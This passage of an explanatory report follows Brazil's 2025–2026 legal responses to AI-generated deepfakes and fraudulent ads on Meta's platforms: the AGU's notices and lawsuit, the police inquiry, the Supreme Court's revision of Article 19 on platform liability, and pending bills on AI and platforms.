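Better evidence may exist. Meta may have records of how many accounts played the video before its removal, how many shared it and when. Palver could check how many of its 18,000 messages included the video, and whether talk of a Pix tax then grew faster in the groups that received it than in similar groups that did not.

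## The demands on Meta and the dispute over platform liability

The AGU gave Facebook 24 hours to remove the 9 January video. According to Grupo JML, the AGU argued that the video broke Facebook's Terms of Use, which forbid using the platform for illegal purposes. It also cited the Community Standards, which recommend removing material that could interfere with political processes. If Facebook kept the video up, the AGU wanted it to carry a warning that AI had generated and manipulated the content.

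The AGU's notice was an extrajudicial notification, which Facebook could refuse. Digital Policy Alert describes it as an order, but the AGU had no power to order a removal. Under Article 19 as it then stood, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to take the post down. Coutinho (2026) explains in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras* that platforms had no legal duty to remove most unlawful content just because a user or an authority complained.

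The AGU appealed to Facebook's own rules, which the company could enforce without a judge. If Facebook had refused, the AGU would have had to convince a judge that the video was unlawful.

Meta removed the video, according to The Brazilian Report, but it is not known whether the company met the 24-hour deadline or whether copies stayed online. Anyone who had saved the file could have reposted it or forwarded it on WhatsApp.

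### A government's demand about its own minister

One objection is that a government should not decide which videos about its own ministers people may see. The AGU unit that handles such cases acts on requests from the president's communications secretariat and the Finance Ministry, according to Secom's *AGU seeks legal action against Meta to curb social media scams* (2025). Haddad ran the Finance Ministry, so this arrangement lets a minister's own staff ask government lawyers to seek the removal of a video that mocks him, and no judge or other independent person checks the request first.

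Facebook was free to refuse the government's demand, but such a demand carries more weight than an ordinary user's complaint because the government can sue the company and press for stricter laws. It did both within five months. Under such pressure, a company may delete a lawful joke to avoid trouble, and the person who posted it has little chance to object beforehand.

In its defence, the AGU was objecting to a video that attributed invented statements to a minister, not to an opinion about taxes. People need to know what ministers have actually announced. But a prominent label would have dealt with most of the deception, so the AGU would have had a stronger case if it had asked for one first.

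The objection is stronger in some of the AGU's other cases. Congresso em Foco reports that the AGU asked platforms to remove an AI-altered video of the presidential adviser Celso Amorim hugging Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which opposition influencers had shared. The clip opened with real footage of Amorim greeting Maduro at the presidential palace in Caracas. The AGU complained that the video distorted Brazil's position on the Venezuelan crisis, which is a matter of political argument as well as fact. In May 2025, after a request from the president's communications secretariat, the AGU asked Meta to remove posts about a diplomatic mission (*Notificação Extrajudicial*, 2025).

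Courts can also order platforms to remove videos. OECD's *Brazilian Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Defamatory Political Video* (2025) describes a case in which the Partido Liberal, Bolsonaro's party, used AI to make fake interviews comparing supporters of Lula's Workers' Party to drug users. A court ordered the party and Meta to take the video down. Judges can still get such cases wrong, but they do not work for the politician in the video. However, a false story can spread widely before a court rules.

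### The notice about fact-checking

On 10 January the AGU (2025) sent Meta a second notice, which asked for information but did not demand any removals. Three days earlier Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced that the company would replace its fact-checking programme, in which outside journalists and specialists assessed posts, with "community notes", which are corrections written by users. Federal prosecutors had already written to Facebook on 8 January as part of an inquiry they had opened in 2021, as MPF's *Ofício nº 101/2025* (2025) records.

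The AGU gave Meta 72 hours to explain how it would protect fundamental rights, including through the design of its algorithms. It asked whether users would have a new channel for reporting violations and whether Meta would publish data on community notes, such as who wrote most of them and how often they contradicted each other. Brasil de Fato reported that the AGU's head, Messias, raised the possibility of going to court if Meta did not answer.

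These questions were based on the idea that platforms have a duty of care, meaning that they must take reasonable steps to prevent harm instead of waiting for complaints about individual posts. The argument for such a duty is that Meta decides which posts its systems recommend and can see a false story spreading long before government lawyers write a letter, while removing one video after thousands of people have shared it achieves little.

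Harm is hard to define. In the same notice, the AGU wrote that people must not use platforms to create "disinformation about public policies" or cause panic. Many in the government would have put Ferreira's video in that category, although it was partly right about monitoring. A duty to prevent child abuse or incitement to suicide is fairly clear, but if the duty also covered misleading criticism of a tax rule, Meta would have to judge political arguments in which the government had an interest.

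Meta replied on the evening of 13 January. It said it was ending fact-checking only in the United States "at the moment", according to Brasil de Fato. Congresso em Foco adds that Meta planned to test community notes there before considering other countries, and would keep removing content that threatened public safety or political processes. But its looser hate-speech rules, which allowed users to link homosexuality with mental illness, for example, were already in force in Brazil.

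The AGU responded that the new hate-speech rules did not comply with Brazilian law. It also noted that Meta's representatives had earlier argued in the company's defence before the Supreme Court that its existing policies protected users well enough. Meta had since weakened some of those policies. The AGU called a public hearing to discuss the changes and the duty of care. Brasil de Fato gave the hearing date as 16 January, while Correio Braziliense's *AGU* (2025), printed on 15 January, placed it in the following week.

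Haddad linked the fake videos of him to what he called the alignment of big technology companies with the far right. Meta's announcement may have encouraged some people to post such videos, but the end of fact-checking cannot explain why the 9 January video circulated in Brazil, because the programme was still running there. Meta's changes to its hate-speech rules concerned subjects such as gender and immigration, not invented statements about tax.

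### The police inquiry

On 15 January, the day the government revoked the reporting rule, the AGU asked the Federal Police to investigate who was producing and spreading false information about Pix. It also asked the national consumer secretariat to look into abusive practices that had led to scams, according to Grupo JML's *AGU pede a Polícia Federal e Senacon que investiguem mentiras* (2025). Messias said people acting in good faith had fallen for scams "stimulated by lies about Pix", Congresso em Foco reported. Haddad promised action, criminal if necessary, against those who spread fake news and those who ran the scams.

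Sending someone a bill for a tax that does not exist is fraud, but a person who repeats the rumour may sincerely believe it. An inquiry covering both could cast suspicion on frightened shopkeepers as well as the criminals who exploited their fear. No police findings are publicly known, including on who made the 9 January video.

### The lawsuit over fraud ads

On 28 April 2025 the Advocacia-Geral da União (AGU) sued Facebook Brasil, the company that sells advertising on Meta's platforms in Brazil, over the 1,770 fraudulent ads NetLab had found. The 9 January video was not part of the case. The AGU based its case on consumer law, which let it argue that Meta was responsible for the ads as a business and not merely as a host for other people's speech.

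The AGU treats Meta's users as its consumers, even though they pay nothing. Brazil's Consumer Defence Code protects anyone who "acquires or uses" a service. Someone must pay for the service, but it does not have to be the user, and advertisers pay Meta to reach its users. The code also bans misleading advertising, and the AGU argued that Meta shared responsibility with the advertisers because it sold the space and chose who saw each ad. The AGU described the contract between Meta and the advertisers as an association, which put the case outside the dispute over Article 19 and users' posts.

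A 2011 Superior Court of Justice ruling cited by the AGU only partly supports its case. The court accepted that users of a free internet service are consumers, but it also held that a site is not defective merely because it fails to check what users post in advance. The AGU can answer that the case did not involve paid ads, which Meta already reviews before showing them.

The AGU also argued that a basic review would have caught many of these ads. Some came from private individuals or invented bodies such as "Setor Consumidor" ("Consumer Sector") and carried Brazil's coat of arms. Deepfakes are harder to detect, and 1,244 of the ads (70.3%) were altered with AI. For these, the AGU pointed to the facial-recognition tools Meta was already using against fake celebrity ads in the United Kingdom, South Korea and the European Union. The AGU had found at least 240 more fraudulent ads in searches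 between 2 and 14 April.

Some of the AGU's evidence is weaker. It said a fraudulent account that had spent R$2.5 million was Meta's second-largest advertiser, but the news report it quoted gave the account that rank only among advertisers on social issues, elections and politics.

The AGU asked the court to make Facebook Brasil:

- show within 30 days that it automatically blocks the improper use of federal symbols in ads from unofficial accounts;
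- show within 60 days that it blocks the misuse of public figures' images, including deepfakes, if those figures have asked for protection;
- pay at least R$50,000 for each day it misses either deadline;
- disclose and give up what it earned from the 1,770 ads, and pay collective damages set by the judge, with the money going to a public fund.

An automatic filter would stop some scams but could also block legitimate political advertising, such as an opposition party's ad that shows Haddad's face or the federal coat of arms to criticise a tax. The AGU asked Meta to block only improper uses, but software can recognise a face much more easily than it can tell fraud from criticism.

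The AGU quotes Facebook Brasil's answer to an earlier case in São Paulo, which indicates its likely defence. The company said that it was not Meta's representative or branch, and that it rented out advertising space and passed court orders on to the American parent, which ran Facebook and Instagram. That argument seems weaker in a case about ads, since Facebook Brasil says its business is selling advertising space. It remains unclear how the company answered this lawsuit and whether the judge granted the urgent measures.

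### The Supreme Court changes Article 19

In May 2025 the AGU also raised the Pix episode at the Supreme Court, which was considering two cases about Article 19. According to a Veja article republished by NetLab, the AGU asked the Court to require platforms to monitor the misuse of AI. It again relied on the fraud ads, which provide little evidence about political deepfakes such as the 9 January video.

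The Court's review was under way before the episode. In December 2024, Dias Toffoli, the judge in charge of the cases, had proposed that platforms should be liable for illegal paid content even if nobody had notified them. Facebook had argued against liability based on notices alone. It said that judges should weigh one person's rights against another's, and that making companies do it would lead to censorship.

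In June 2025 the Court held that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it did not protect fundamental rights and democracy well enough. Under the new general rule, a platform can be liable for a user's criminal or otherwise unlawful post if it does not remove the post after being notified. The Court borrowed this mechanism from Article 21, which Congress had written for intimate images published without consent.

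The AGU used the ruling within a month. On 22 July it gave Facebook 24 hours to remove the deepfakes of Central Bank officials Galípolo and Picchetti. It cited Facebook's terms, as it had in January, but now also quoted the Court's new rule, so Facebook risked paying damages if it refused. The AGU also asked for the removal of similar posts that used the same videos, including on Instagram, and of a fake profile posing as the news site G1. The free-expression objection is weak here because the videos were part of a scam.

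Civil-society groups, companies and platforms then filed nine requests for clarification, as Coutinho (2026) reports in *No STF, Toffoli aponta ajustes em decisão sobre Marco Civil da Internet*. The Court settled them on 17 June 2026 and gave platforms 60 days to comply. Richter (2026) quotes the final wording in *STF confirma regras para responsabilizar big techs por conteúdo ilegal*. Under that wording, a platform is not liable if it shows "reasonable doubt" about whether the content was unlawful, an exception missing from the passage the AGU had quoted in July 2025.

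### How the new rule treats a post and an ad

If someone today posted a video like the one of 9 January, without paying to promote it, and the AGU sent Meta the same notice, Meta would have to judge whether the video was unlawful, since a breach of Facebook's own terms would not be enough to make it liable. Richter lists serious categories of content that platforms must remove after a notice, including terrorism, child pornography and incitement to discrimination, but none that covers a false claim about a tax on dogs.

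The AGU could still argue, as it did in July, that the video abused free expression and violated the public's right to information. Meta could reply that the video looked like another "Taxadd" joke, which left reasonable doubt. If a court agreed, Meta would owe nothing for leaving the video up; otherwise, it would share liability for any damage with the person who posted it. A complaint that the video had harmed Haddad's reputation could fall under the old rule, because the Court's 2025 decision still required a court order for crimes against honour, such as defamation.

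The Court's 2025 decision presumes that a platform is liable for paid ads even without a notice. If a fraudster paid Meta to show a deepfake of Haddad offering forgotten bank deposits in return for a fee, a victim who paid the fee could seek compensation from Meta as well as from the fraudster, who may be impossible to find. Meta could escape liability by proving that it acted diligently and removed the ad within a reasonable time, which makes the rule milder than Toffoli's proposal. It would struggle to claim reasonable doubt about an obvious scam.

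The distinction between ads and ordinary posts makes sense because Meta reviews ads before running them and earns money from each one. The new rule may still encourage Meta to remove too many ordinary posts, since the company risks less by deleting a lawful joke than by keeping an unlawful video. The reasonable-doubt exception reduces that pressure, but how much depends on how readily judges accept it.

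### Bills and electoral rules in late 2026

The Court's rule applies until Congress passes a law on platform liability, which it had not done by June 2026. A separate bill to regulate AI, PL 2338/2023, was also pending. In June the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still the deputy responsible for the bill in late August (PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026)).

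Brazil already had stricter rules for election campaigns. The Superior Electoral Court's ban on deepfakes applies even to obvious parody, so a "tax everything" video aimed at a candidate would probably have broken it. In November 2026 the court unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million for disobeying judicial orders during elections, as Alves (2026) reports in *TSE condena Meta a pagar multa de R$ 7,5 milhões*. Judges had already issued orders in those cases, so the fine does not test the Supreme Court's new rule on notices.

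Complaints about fraud ads continued in August 2026, when an organisation accused Meta of profiting from fake ads for Desenrola Brasil, the federal debt-relief programme, and asked for an investigation (Jornal de Brasília, *Entidade acusa Meta de lucrar com anúncios falsos do Desenrola Brasil*, 2026). In October the government suggested that federal prosecutors sue Meta over a lack of transparency in its content moderation. Meta denied interfering in the elections (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula sugere ao MPF ação contra a Meta*, 2026). Federal prosecutors are independent of the government, so they would decide whether to sue, rather than the ministers whom people criticise on Meta's platforms.
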